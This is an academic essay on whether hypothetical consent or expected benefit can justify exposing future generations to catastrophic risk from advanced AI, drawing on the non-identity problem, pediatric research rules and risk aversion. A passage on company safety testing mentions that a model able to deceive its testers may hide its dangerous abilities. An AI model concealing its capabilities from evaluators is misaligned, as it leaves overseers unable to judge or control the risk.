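# Hypothetical Consent and Expected Benefit as Justifications for Imposing AI Risk on Future People

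## The argument from future people's interests

Hypothetical consent and expected benefit are two ways to justify exposing a person to a risk they never agreed to. Hypothetical consent is consent that someone did not give but would have given if asked under specified conditions. For example, a surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim can argue that the victim would have agreed. A defense from expected benefit holds that the risk is acceptable because, given the chances of good and bad outcomes, the person has better prospects with the risk than without it. This defense does not depend on what the person would have said.

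Hypothetical consent and expected benefit matter most as justifications when nobody can ask the person concerned, as with small children, unconscious patients and people not yet born. Some hold that they can also justify a gamble on advanced AI. Building it could go very well or very badly, and people born later will live with the result but cannot agree to it now. On this view, the gamble can still be fair to them if it is a good one for them, much as a guardian may accept risky surgery for a child.

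Actual consent is hard to obtain even from living people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, contrasts AI companies with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge but asks his passengers first. The companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström grants that the medical rule of informed consent does not apply neatly to large engineering projects. Giving every affected person a veto would stop almost all such projects, but anything less leaves some people bearing a risk they did not agree to. He looks instead to democratic consent from an electorate that understands the danger. People born in the next century cannot vote in such an election, so justifying the gamble to them requires a substitute for actual consent.

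### The premises

The argument that offers one has four steps:

1. One may impose a risk on a person who cannot consent if running the risk is in that person's interest ex ante (before anyone knows the outcome), or if the person would consent to it.
2. A guardian's choice of risky surgery for a child shows this. The child cannot consent and the operation may kill her, yet the guardian does her no wrong by choosing it when her prospects without it are worse.
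3. Developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has positive expected value for future people.
4. Future people stand to the gamble on AI as the child stands to the surgery.

It follows that developing frontier AI can be fair to future people although none of them can consent.

The two conditions joined by "or" in premise 1 can each hold without the other. A daredevil may consent to a jump that is bad for him, and a devout patient may refuse a transfusion that would save her life. The guardian in premise 2 introduces proxy consent, which one person gives on behalf of another who cannot consent. Parents have the authority to give it for their children. Premise 4 assumes either that someone has this authority for future people or that no one needs it.

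The sections "Consent, guardians and risky surgery" and "Justifying a risk to each person it affects" discuss premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 depends on odds that differ between people alive now and people born later. "The gamble for people already alive" covers the first group, and "Why later people lose little by waiting" covers the second. The next three sections examine premise 4, discussing who would exist after each outcome, speaking of future people by description, and whether people who owe their existence to the gamble can complain of it. Bostrom (2026) uses the surgical comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but applies it only to people who already exist.

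### Ex ante and ex post

We can judge a choice ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, by the chances each person faces, or ex post, by how people fare in the actual outcome.

Suppose a six-year-old girl has a heart defect. Without an operation she will live another 10 years. The operation gives her a 90% chance of another 60 years and a 10% chance of dying during surgery. Her expected remaining life with the operation is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54 years, against 10 without it, so ex ante the operation is in her interest. Now suppose she dies during surgery. Ex post, the operation was worse for her than doing nothing, by 10 years of life. Her parents can truthfully say both that they chose in her interest and that the choice turned out terribly for her.

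Premise 1 needs the ex ante standard. If only the ex post standard counted, no one could justify to a patient an operation that killed her, however good her chances had been. But the ex ante standard is permissive if it counts only expected years. The girl's operation would then stay worthwhile until the risk of death passed five in six, since even a one-in-five chance of 60 years comes to 12 expected years. Many parents would refuse at a much lower risk, which suggests that a person's interest ex ante may involve more than an average.

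Both kinds of judgment compare possible lives of the same girl. She would live ten years without the operation, and would either live sixty more or die if she had it.

### What the gamble can lead to

The operation has two possible results, whereas building advanced AI has three that need separate treatment. There is also the option of not building it.

*Success* means that the technology works as hoped and benefits people broadly. Assuming broad benefit puts the argument in its most favorable form, because it rules out the objection that only a few people would benefit.

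A *survivable catastrophe* is a disaster after which people still exist but have much worse lives than success would have brought. A war fought with AI-designed weapons could be one, and so could a tyranny that AI makes impossible to overthrow.

*Extinction* leaves no later people at all. It kills everyone alive at the time and prevents any further births.

*Restraint* is the decision not to build advanced AI. Under restraint, people continue to be born and to face disease, old age and other dangers.

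Survivable catastrophe and extinction differ in a way that matters for consent and complaint. A survivable catastrophe may leave billions of later people with ruined lives who could ask why an earlier generation took the risk, while extinction would leave no such people.

Experts think the bad results are real possibilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments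 add no further AI-specific safeguards. Neither set of figures is an estimate of extinction risk. Humanity could survive the loss of a tenth of its people, and a severe financial crash could meet the threshold that Saeri and colleagues used (for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) without ruining the lives of later generations.

With the outcomes separated, premise 3 becomes a weighted sum. Write *p* for the probability of a result if advanced AI goes ahead, and *V* for how well future people fare in it. The premise is then that

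*p*(success) × *V*(success) + *p*(survivable catastrophe) × *V*(survivable catastrophe) + *p*(extinction) × *V*(extinction) > *V*(restraint),

where the three probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the girl's sum. In hers, though, every term was a number of years in a single life. The sum for future people has that feature only if the same people would live after success, after a survivable catastrophe and under restraint, and there is strong reason to think that they would not.

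### The non-identity problem

The reason comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares two women in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will have a disease that kills at the age of forty. With the treatment, the child will live to eighty. Refusing it would clearly be much worse for her child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease who will live to eighty.

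Most people think that Clare ought to wait. In Ruth's case, they can explain their judgment by saying that the other choice would be worse for her child, but they cannot say this in Clare's case. If Clare had waited, she would have had a different child, and the one who dies at forty would never have existed. Forty years of good life are not worse for that child than no life. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying that a choice harms people who would not have existed without it and whose lives are worth living. Clare's two possible children are contingent people, who exist in some possible outcomes and not in others.

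Public policies put whole societies in Clare's position. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argues that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time they did, you would never have existed. You came from a particular egg and sperm, and a month's difference would have changed the egg, while even a few seconds' difference would almost certainly have changed the sperm. He means this as a claim about what would in fact have happened, which philosophers can accept whatever their view of personal identity. A large policy changes the details of daily life, so over time people marry different partners, and the couples who would have married anyway conceive at different moments. Parfit remarked that a British miners' strike in 1974, which led television to close down an hour early, altered the timing of thousands of conceptions. The share of people who owe their existence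 to the policy grows "like ripples in a pool", until after a century or two nobody is alive who would have been born either way. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented. McMahan (2021), writing about large shifts in energy and social policy, expects that after 100 years the vast majority of people will owe their existence to such a shift.

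The best-known cases involved nuclear waste. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit describes a technician who lazily chooses not to check a tank of buried waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. If he had checked the tank, the same people would have been born and would have escaped the catastrophe. His choice is therefore worse for his victims in the ordinary sense, and the fact that they did not exist when he made it does not excuse him. Parfit notes that someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old child ten years later.

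Parfit discussed this alongside the Risky Policy, in which a community must choose between two energy policies, and the riskier one brings a somewhat higher standard of living for a century or two. In the version he gave the following year in *Reasons and Persons*, the community buries nuclear waste where there is no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries, although the waste will stay radioactive for thousands of years. Many centuries later the ground has changed, and an earthquake releases the radiation. The radiation gives thousands of people, all born after the release, an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about forty, and their lives are well worth living until then.

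The human toll resembles the one that the technician causes. But the Risky Policy has influenced marriages and conceptions for centuries, and none of its victims would have been born under the safe policy, so the community cannot be said to have made them worse off. This result does not depend on whether bringing someone into existence counts as a benefit. If it does, the Risky Policy benefited its victims, and if it does not, the policy was still no worse for them than the alternative. The only exception would be people whose lives as a whole were worse than nothing, and Parfit stipulates that there are none.

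Philosophers have drawn three conclusions. Some hold that a choice cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody, so the objection to the Risky Policy fails. This position fits naturally with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Others think that an objection remains but is weaker than the objection to the technician. Parfit thought it was just as strong, on the ground that other people could have lived instead and been spared the disease. He conceded in 2017 that most people did not yet agree with him. In the encyclopedia entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, Roberts (2024) still places the question among the most challenging in population ethics.

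The same reasoning applies to AI. Deciding whether to build advanced AI would change daily life at least as much as choosing an energy policy, so people born long after a survivable catastrophe would be in the position of the earthquake's victims, not the technician's. That appears to help the argument, because as long as their lives are worth living, they cannot say that the gamble left them worse off. Crespi (2011), writing about radioactive waste storage, concludes that we have no ethical obligations to sufficiently distant generations, since they would endorse any policy that was a necessary condition of their existence. Parfit also thought that such people might waive their rights. On Crespi's reasoning, the "would consent" half of premise 1 is satisfied almost automatically, for careless dumping as well as careful storage, since the people each policy brought into being would endorse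 it.

The same facts also raise a problem for the part of the premise about interests. In the 1983 essay, Parfit considered a comparison with surgery. A surgeon saves an unconscious patient from blindness, but the operation leaves a scar on her face. Although he cannot ask her, he is justified because he knows that the operation is not worse for her. A community that chooses the Risky Policy cannot ask its victims either, and it also knows that the choice is not worse for them. Parfit found two differences. The patient keeps her sight, which makes up for the scar, whereas the victims of the Risky Policy owe it only their existence, and it is disputed whether that is a benefit. And without the operation, the same patient would have woken up blind, whereas under the safe policy different people would have lived, without the disease. The girl with the heart defect is like the surgeon's patient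 in both respects. She still has her ten years if her parents refuse the operation, but if the present generation refuses the gamble on AI, most of the people who would have lived a century after a success will never be born.

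## Consent, guardians and risky surgery

The parents of the six-year-old girl with the heart defect could defend her operation by appealing to proxy consent or hypothetical consent, or simply by arguing that it gave her far better prospects.

None of these gives the girl the control over what happens to her that actual consent gives an adult, including the power to refuse something good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body is impermissible without her informed and voluntary consent, unless other people are in severe danger. This holds even if the operation would help her, her doctors recommend it, and she agreed to it repeatedly before changing her mind.

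Premise 1 of the argument for the gamble on AI lets a defender rely on either benefit or hypothetical consent. These are separate options only if hypothetical consent adds some justification beyond what benefit already provides.

### Does hypothetical consent add anything?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that hypothetical consent in most cases adds nothing to a justification. He was replying to John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice by arguing that rational people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, "is no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to throw the hand in if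 someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. But reminding him of that only draws attention to the fairness of the solution, which would be just as good an argument if nobody mentioned agreement.

Sometimes hypothetical agreement does not point to a good argument. A man who does not know that his painting is valuable would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns its value. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

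Dworkin made an exception for emergencies. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding has good reason to ask whether the man would accept a transfusion if he were conscious. If he would, the doctor's decision matches what the man wanted at the time, and the man loses nothing by not being consulted. That helps to justify the transfusion even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and then condemns the doctor.

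Dworkin was also wary of appeals to antecedent interest, a person's interest ex ante. A bet on the horse with the best odds is in the bettor's antecedent interest even if the horse loses, but this kind of interest changes with what people know. Before a race, someone with a ticket on a longshot might do well to sell it for twice what he paid. That does not entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the longshot is about to win. This is not a problem for the girl's parents, because the surgeon operates on the same evidence they had when they chose. It matters more for a project that takes decades. Even if building advanced AI were a good bet for later people on today's evidence, that would not justify continuing after the odds had worsened.

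The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, offers a partial defense of hypothetical consent. He takes two objections seriously. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. A thirsty person gets no relief from the thought that there would have been water if things had been different. The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own:

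1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because she wants to go on living, loves her family and has projects to finish.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's reasons for living, and her hypothetical consent drops out.

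Enoch accepts the argument's claim that the doctor's permission to proceed depends on the patient's reasons, but denies that this makes her consent irrelevant. He compares her consent to solubility in water. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble, but an explanation of some biological effect may need only the fact that it is soluble. Similarly, the patient might consent out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or blind obedience to doctors. If the doctor may proceed in all these cases, what matters is her consent, not her particular reason for it.

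Enoch describes three unconscious patients who need transfusions and would benefit equally. The first would gladly accept. The second would refuse because needles terrify him, and the third, a Christian Scientist, would refuse on religious grounds. Enoch thinks that the doctor may treat the first two, and that treating the third is at least more troubling. Benefit cannot explain the difference, and neither can predicting what each would say, since the second and third would both refuse. Enoch's explanation is that the second patient sees his fear as foreign to him and would like to be rid of it, while the Christian Scientist's belief is part of who she is. On his view, hypothetical consent matters when it reflects the values a person identifies with.

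Hypothetical consent protects only one of two things that people want from autonomy. Enoch calls it *non-alienation*, meaning that a person's life fits her own deep commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, or having the final say. If his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, she does not threaten any of his deep commitments. But the decision is his, and she cannot justify her refusal by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch argues that politics is largely about sovereignty. A dictator who governed in line with all his subjects' deepest values would still be a dictator, so Enoch considers hypothetical-consent theories of political authority "hopeless".

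His account counts against using hypothetical consent to justify a gamble on AI for adults alive today. They can speak for themselves, and a decision that would remake their whole society looks more like an exercise of political authority than like emergency medicine. People born in the next century have made no decision that the gamble could override, but they also have no commitments yet for anyone to respect. Some of them may welcome advanced technology, and others may reject it as firmly as the Christian Scientist rejects blood. A decision-maker today can only assume that they will want what almost everyone wants, such as health and freedom, and infer their consent from the benefit of getting enough of it. Enoch's reply does not help here, because it applies when consent would count whatever the reasons behind it. Imagining what future people would say may still help someone notice a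 drawback they would mind, but it adds very little, as a justification, to the claim that the gamble is good for them.

### What parents' consent is based on

A small child is in a similar position, since she has not yet formed values that a doctor could consult. In the 1970s the American theologians Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick disagreed about what entitles parents to consent on her behalf to non-therapeutic research, meaning experiments that are not intended to help her. Byrne (1979), in *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children*, compares the two positions.

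Ramsey held that consent makes the researcher and the subject partners in a common cause. He called the duty to respect this partnership the "canon of loyalty". He argued that a child cannot enter such a partnership and that no adult can volunteer her for it. In his view, parents may agree to an untested drug or operation if other remedies have failed and the treatment may help her recover. They may not agree to an experiment that serves only other people, even if it is harmless.

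McCormick argued that parents may consent to a child's treatment because life and health are goods that everyone ought to pursue, so it is reasonable to presume that the child would choose them. He argued that people also ought to help others when doing so is almost no burden. We may therefore presume that the child would agree to research with no discernible risk and no notable pain or inconvenience, if it promised considerable benefit to others. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* contrasts this "argument from ought" with substituted judgment, in which a proxy tries to work out what a particular patient would choose.

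A third theologian, William May, rejected the presumption altogether. A small child is not a moral agent, so she has no obligations from which anyone could infer her consent. Her parents' obligation to care for her is what justifies treating her. Byrne agrees, citing cases in which a court orders a transfusion for a dying child against her parents' wishes. The court acts on the state's obligation to her without presuming anything about her will. Byrne nevertheless sides with McCormick on harmless research, provided the parents pay attention to how the child reacts. *On children and proxy consent* (1978) develops Ramsey's suggestion that people should discuss these cases in a "language of need" instead of a language of consent.

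May and Byrne have the stronger argument. McCormick's presumption is like the appeal to agreement in the poker game, because the claim about what someone would accept rests entirely on a claim about what is right. By the same reasoning, anyone who believes that people ought to support technological progress could presume that future generations consent to its risks, although McCormick himself refused to presume consent to any real risk. If the parents' duty of care is what justifies the operation, premise 2 does not support hypothetical consent. It shows that someone responsible for a child may choose a dangerous treatment that the child needs.

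### The conditions on a guardian

Small changes to the girl's case show how much depends on its details. In the original case, the operation offers her an expected 54 years of life, compared with 10 without it.

Suppose first that the operation would do nothing for her heart but would teach surgeons how to save other children. The expected benefit to children overall might be enormous, but her parents could not say the risk was worth taking for her sake. A guardian's justification requires that the child who bears the risk also stands to gain.

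The untreated condition must also be serious. If she could expect 50 years without surgery, the operation would still offer four more expected years, but few parents would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing her now for that gain.

Suppose a surgeon at another hospital could achieve the same result with a 3% risk of death. The child's expected remaining life would then be 0.97 × 60 = 58.2 years. The original operation is still far better than doing nothing, but parents who chose it over the safer one would fail her.

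We would also trust the parents' decision less if the girl's father owned shares in the company that makes the replacement valve, or if the parents had never asked how many children die during the operation. These failures of loyalty and information do not change her odds, but they make it less likely that her parents have judged the odds well or put her first.

US rules on research with children contain versions of most of these conditions. In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects said that limiting research to people who can consent would not resolve the ethical concerns about children. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has rules that cover research it conducts or supports, and they require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to approve each study.

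Section 46.405 covers studies with more than minimal risk that may directly benefit the child. The board must find that the expected benefit to the children in the study justifies the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as favorable to them as that of the available alternatives. One parent's permission can be enough, and researchers must normally seek the child's agreement if she can give it.

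When a study offers no direct benefit, section 46.406 limits risk much more strictly, to a "minor increase over minimal risk", and the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the children's own disorder or condition. Both parents must normally agree. These rules allow far more than Ramsey would and slightly more than McCormick, who would not accept any discernible risk. For a ward of the state in such a study, the board must appoint an advocate who acts in the child's best interests and has no ties to the research, the investigators or the guardian organization.

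The comparison with alternatives is stricter than premise 2, which requires only that the child's prospects would be worse without the operation. A developer could show that building advanced AI is better for later people than never building it and still fail a test like section 46.405's, because waiting to build it more safely might be better still. If haste mainly benefits people alive now, who would get cures sooner, while the added danger extends to everyone born later, then imposing that danger resembles experimenting on children for the good of others. Under section 46.406, HHS would allow only a small risk in such a study.

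### Rescue or enhancement

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a reason why the seriousness of the untreated condition matters so much. She distinguishes harming someone to spare them a greater harm from harming them to provide a "pure benefit", a good that does not consist in removing or preventing harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if there is no other way to pull him out of a burning car, but not to give him an extraordinary memory, even if he would be better off on balance.

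Shiffrin's main example involves a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighboring island. The islanders are not in need. He cannot reach or speak to them, so he drops cubes of gold from an airplane, each worth $5 million, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks the arm of an islander, Unlucky. Unlucky admits that he is better off overall and is in some ways glad that it happened, but he is not sure he would have agreed to the risk beforehand. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy owes him compensation. We would not think so, or not as readily, if Wealthy had broken Unlucky's arm while saving his life.

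Shiffrin uses the case to raise doubts about having children. Every life contains serious burdens, and nobody can ask a person's permission before creating her. Parents might appeal to her hypothetical consent, as rescuers do, but Shiffrin gives four reasons for doubting that they can:

- If they do not create her, she will not suffer any great harm.
- If they do create her, the harms she suffers may be very severe.
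- She cannot escape the condition they impose on her without a high cost.
- Their guess about what she would consent to is not based on anything about her in particular.

Shiffrin thinks that having children is morally more complicated than people usually suppose, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens of life. She does not conclude that having children is always wrong.

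All four doubts also apply to people whom the gamble on AI would bring into existence. A tyranny that AI makes impossible to overthrow is a severe harm that would be very hard to escape. The last doubt also follows from Enoch's account, since no one today knows anything about these people as individuals.

Shiffrin's distinction may not be firm. Parents teach their children to ski and ride horses, and few of us think they need an emergency to justify the risk of a broken wrist. It is also unclear whether slowing old age would prevent a harm or add a benefit. Still, the distinction does not have to be exact to matter here. Ski lessons carry a small risk for a modest benefit, but pursuing AI means accepting a chance of catastrophe, which is much easier to justify as a rescue than as an improvement to lives that would have been good anyway.

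Success with AI would probably bring some of each. A cure for cancer spares people pain and early death, whereas greater wealth for people who already live comfortably is closer to Wealthy's gold. Defenders of AI reply that the comparison with comfortable islanders is mistaken because the status quo is dangerous. Häggström discusses a version of this reply from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction. Aaronson argued that humanity faces so many other threats that the hope of AI protecting us from them is worth a risk of that size.

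The reply's success depends on how large the other dangers are and how much of them AI would remove. Suppose they have a 5% chance of destroying humanity, and successful AI would halve it. Accepting Aaronson's 2% would then lower the total extinction risk from 5% to about 4.5%. If the other dangers came to only 1%, eliminating all of them would not offset a 2% risk from AI, and the rest of the justification would have to come from the benefits of success. Häggström adds that a limit of this kind is misleading if each company applies it to each new model. At 2% per release, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. He judged the actual risk in 2025 to be well into double-digit percentages, and he puts the burden on developers to show, before they release a model, that the danger is small.

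The girl would die at sixteen without surgery. Developing AI would be a rescue in the same sense only if later people would face a comparable danger were its development restrained, and if taking the risk were the best way to avoid that danger. Disease and war make the first condition plausible for some later people, but the second needs separate evidence.

### How cautious a proxy should be

A reasonable person may turn down a risk even when its expected value is positive. Economists and philosophers call this preference for safer options risk aversion. A guardian can ask a patient's spouse or friend how the patient feels about risk, but nobody can ask this about people who have not been born.

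The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, criticize this proposal and a related one from Richard Pettigrew. Both proposals use risk-weighted expected utility theory. To value a gamble with two outcomes, one starts with the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. The weight is the probability itself for a risk-neutral person and something smaller, such as the square of the probability, for a risk-averse person.

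With squared probabilities, the girl's operation is worth 0.9² × 60 = 48.6 years, still far more than ten, so even very cautious parents could choose it. They would accept a risk of death of up to about 59%, compared with 83% for parents who counted only expected years.

The case for gambling on AI may be less robust. Suppose someone's life would be worth 100 after success, 50 under restraint and 10 after a survivable catastrophe, and that success has a 60% chance and extinction is impossible. The expected value of the gamble is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, which is higher than the 50 from restraint. If a risk-averse proxy squares the probability of success, the gamble's value falls to 10 + 0.6² × 90 = 42.4, which is lower than 50. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that proxies who agree on the odds can still decide differently because of their attitudes to risk.

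Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should usually take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They argue that such attitudes do not reflect what is in a person's best interest, and they support this with an example. Ann and Bob are both risk-averse in the way that Buchak's theory allows. Each prefers a certain small benefit to a gamble that offers a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing and otherwise the small one. When the safe option is not available, each prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. This table shows two policies and what each person would receive:

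| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | small | small | small |
| First policy: Bob | large | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | large | nothing | small |
| Second policy: Bob | small | small | nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which, so an impartial policymaker would presumably find them equally good. If Ann's and Bob's preferences showed what was in their best interest, though, the first policy would be better for both of them and so better overall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising way to resolve this conflict is to deny that such preferences show what is best for people.

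Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object to giving cautious attitudes extra weight. This treats the complaint that we took too much risk as more important than the complaint that we took too little, and Buchak herself concedes that this looks unprincipled. Pettigrew supports the extra weight with the example of a lead hiker who must decide in bad weather whether to continue towards a magnificent view. The hiker is roped to the others and cannot consult them, but knows that some are cautious. Most people think the group should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation: the hiker should avoid exposing people to significant risks of harm without their consent. This explains why it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the friend may be risk-averse. They do not insist that such a duty exists, but if it does, it counts against imposing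 the risks of AI on anyone who has not agreed to them, whatever that person's attitude to risk.

Choosing for people not yet born creates a further difficulty, because our decision may affect how they feel about risk. In another of their examples, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties who would grow up to be cautious and is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and have a moderately good life. Whichever child she has, that child's own attitude to risk implies that she should have chosen the other option.

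Great caution does not necessarily favor restraint, either. Pettigrew has considered the idea that a sufficiently risk-averse person should want to hasten human extinction, because extinction would rule out a long and miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that it would be better to tackle the causes of such a future directly, for example by preventing permanent totalitarianism.

They make an exception to their criticism for legal proxies and elected representatives, who may have reason to consider the attitudes of the people they represent. Someone who claims to choose for future people as their guardian is claiming to be a proxy, and so cannot easily dismiss the possibility that many of those people would refuse the bet.

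### Could AI developers be guardians?

Parental permission serves the child's welfare, and *Children and bioethics* notes that it also checks the power of whoever is asking for consent. A surgeon who gave himself permission to operate on children would remove that check, as would AI companies that claimed to consent to their own projects on behalf of future people.

Their loyalty is also questionable. Häggström suggests several reasons why companies keep building systems that their own leaders consider dangerous: commercial incentives, confidence that they can handle the technical problems, and the belief that someone else will build the systems if they do not. He also thinks that each company believes humanity will be safer if that company builds them first. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders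 of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

Some of these motives are compatible with concern for later generations. A developer who expects a reckless rival to go ahead anyway might reduce the danger by getting there first, much as parents might choose the better of two risky surgeons. But that only defends one company's decision when it can't stop its rivals, and doesn't show that the gamble as a whole is fair to future people. A conflict of interest doesn't show that the gamble is a bad one either, since a surgeon who profits from an operation may be right to recommend it, but it is a reason to want a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain.

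The companies know that the risk exists. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and the low end of that range equals the risk of death in the girl's operation. Häggström thinks the companies lack a reliable way to measure the danger. Under the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI tested its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. Häggström sees three problems with such tests. No finite number of tests can cover everything that may happen after release. A model that can deceive its testers may hide its abilities, so the results are trustworthy only if the testers already know that it will not deceive them. And testers must use the model before they know whether it is safe to use. The companies also cannot calculate the odds from past cases, as a surgeon can for a child's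 parents, because no transition to superintelligence has ever happened.

### Asking people who can answer

Living people, unlike future people, can speak for themselves, but Häggström finds no workable way to obtain informed consent from each of them. He argues that giving everyone a veto would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth. He objects to weaker procedures by citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that a procedure does not deserve to be called informed consent if individuals cannot opt out. Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, perhaps the closest comparison to AI, because it too would affect almost everyone on the planet.

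He still asks for democratic consent because, even if the companies succeed without causing a catastrophe, he expects them to disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society, and he considers it an injustice to do this to people without their agreement. He has in mind elections in which the risks of AI are central to the campaign. In August 2025 he saw neither such campaigns nor an informed electorate, although polls from 2023 and 2025 suggested to him that a silent majority, at least in the West, wanted to slow the race to superintelligence.

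Such an election would partly respect what Enoch calls sovereignty, since the people governed would have a say, but it could not do this for anyone born afterwards. Voters would be acting as guardians for later generations, and they too might have a conflict of interest if they stood to receive the benefits of AI early and leave much of the risk to their descendants.

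## Justifying a risk to each person it affects

A guardian who chooses surgery for a child weighs only one person's prospects. Building advanced AI would expose billions of people to a gamble at the same time, and a gamble that improves each person's prospects may still leave some far worse off than others. We will assume for now that the same people will exist whatever anyone decides, which makes it easier to see when better prospects for everyone justify a risk.

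### Better prospects for everyone

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that an option is better if it gives every affected person better prospects. Its appeal is clearest in an example from the philosopher Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, attaches figures to it. A virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one of three:

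- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyze one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. One child's result does not affect another's.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

Rüger gives full health a value of 10, death 0, and life with one paralyzed leg 8. For Ann, one of the children, expected utility is then 8 with Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with Vaccine 2. Anyone thinking only of Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so it seems that we should choose Vaccine 2 for all of them, even though we expect about 1,000 to die. We could tell the parents of each child who died that we did what was best for that child on the evidence we had. If we chose Vaccine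 1, we could not say this to anyone. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but eventually rejects it.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) defines expected utility so that an option has higher expected utility for a child exactly when an ideally rational guardian, attending only to the child's interests, would prefer it. Expected utility therefore reflects more than the average number of years lived. Assigning a value of 8 to life with a paralyzed leg means that this guardian would accept up to a 20% risk of the child's death to avoid the paralysis. If the guardian would accept at most a 1% risk, the value would be 9.9, and Vaccine 2 would still have the higher expected utility.

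### Contractualism under risk

Frick's case belongs to a debate within contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles no one could reasonably reject. In the version developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people can object to a principle only because of what it does to them individually, and nobody may add their objections together. On this view, we should save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because no single headache sufferer has an objection comparable to that of the person who would die.

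Contractualists disagree about how to apply this when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists discount each complaint by the probability of the harm, so a complaint about a 0.1% risk of death is a thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Ex post contractualists consider the likely outcome, so if someone will almost certainly die, that person has a full-strength complaint, whoever it turns out to be. Scanlon first took the ex post side and later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

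Both sides prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Under Vaccine 3, each of the 1,000 identified children loses a life worth 8, while under Vaccine 1 the other children lose only the difference between 10 and 8. But ex ante contractualists choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 because it improves every child's prospects. Ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1 because some children will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and each will have lost far more than a working leg. Rüger thinks ex post contractualists would probably be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3. Frick considers that a mistake, because knowing that someone will die is different from knowing of a particular person that they will die.

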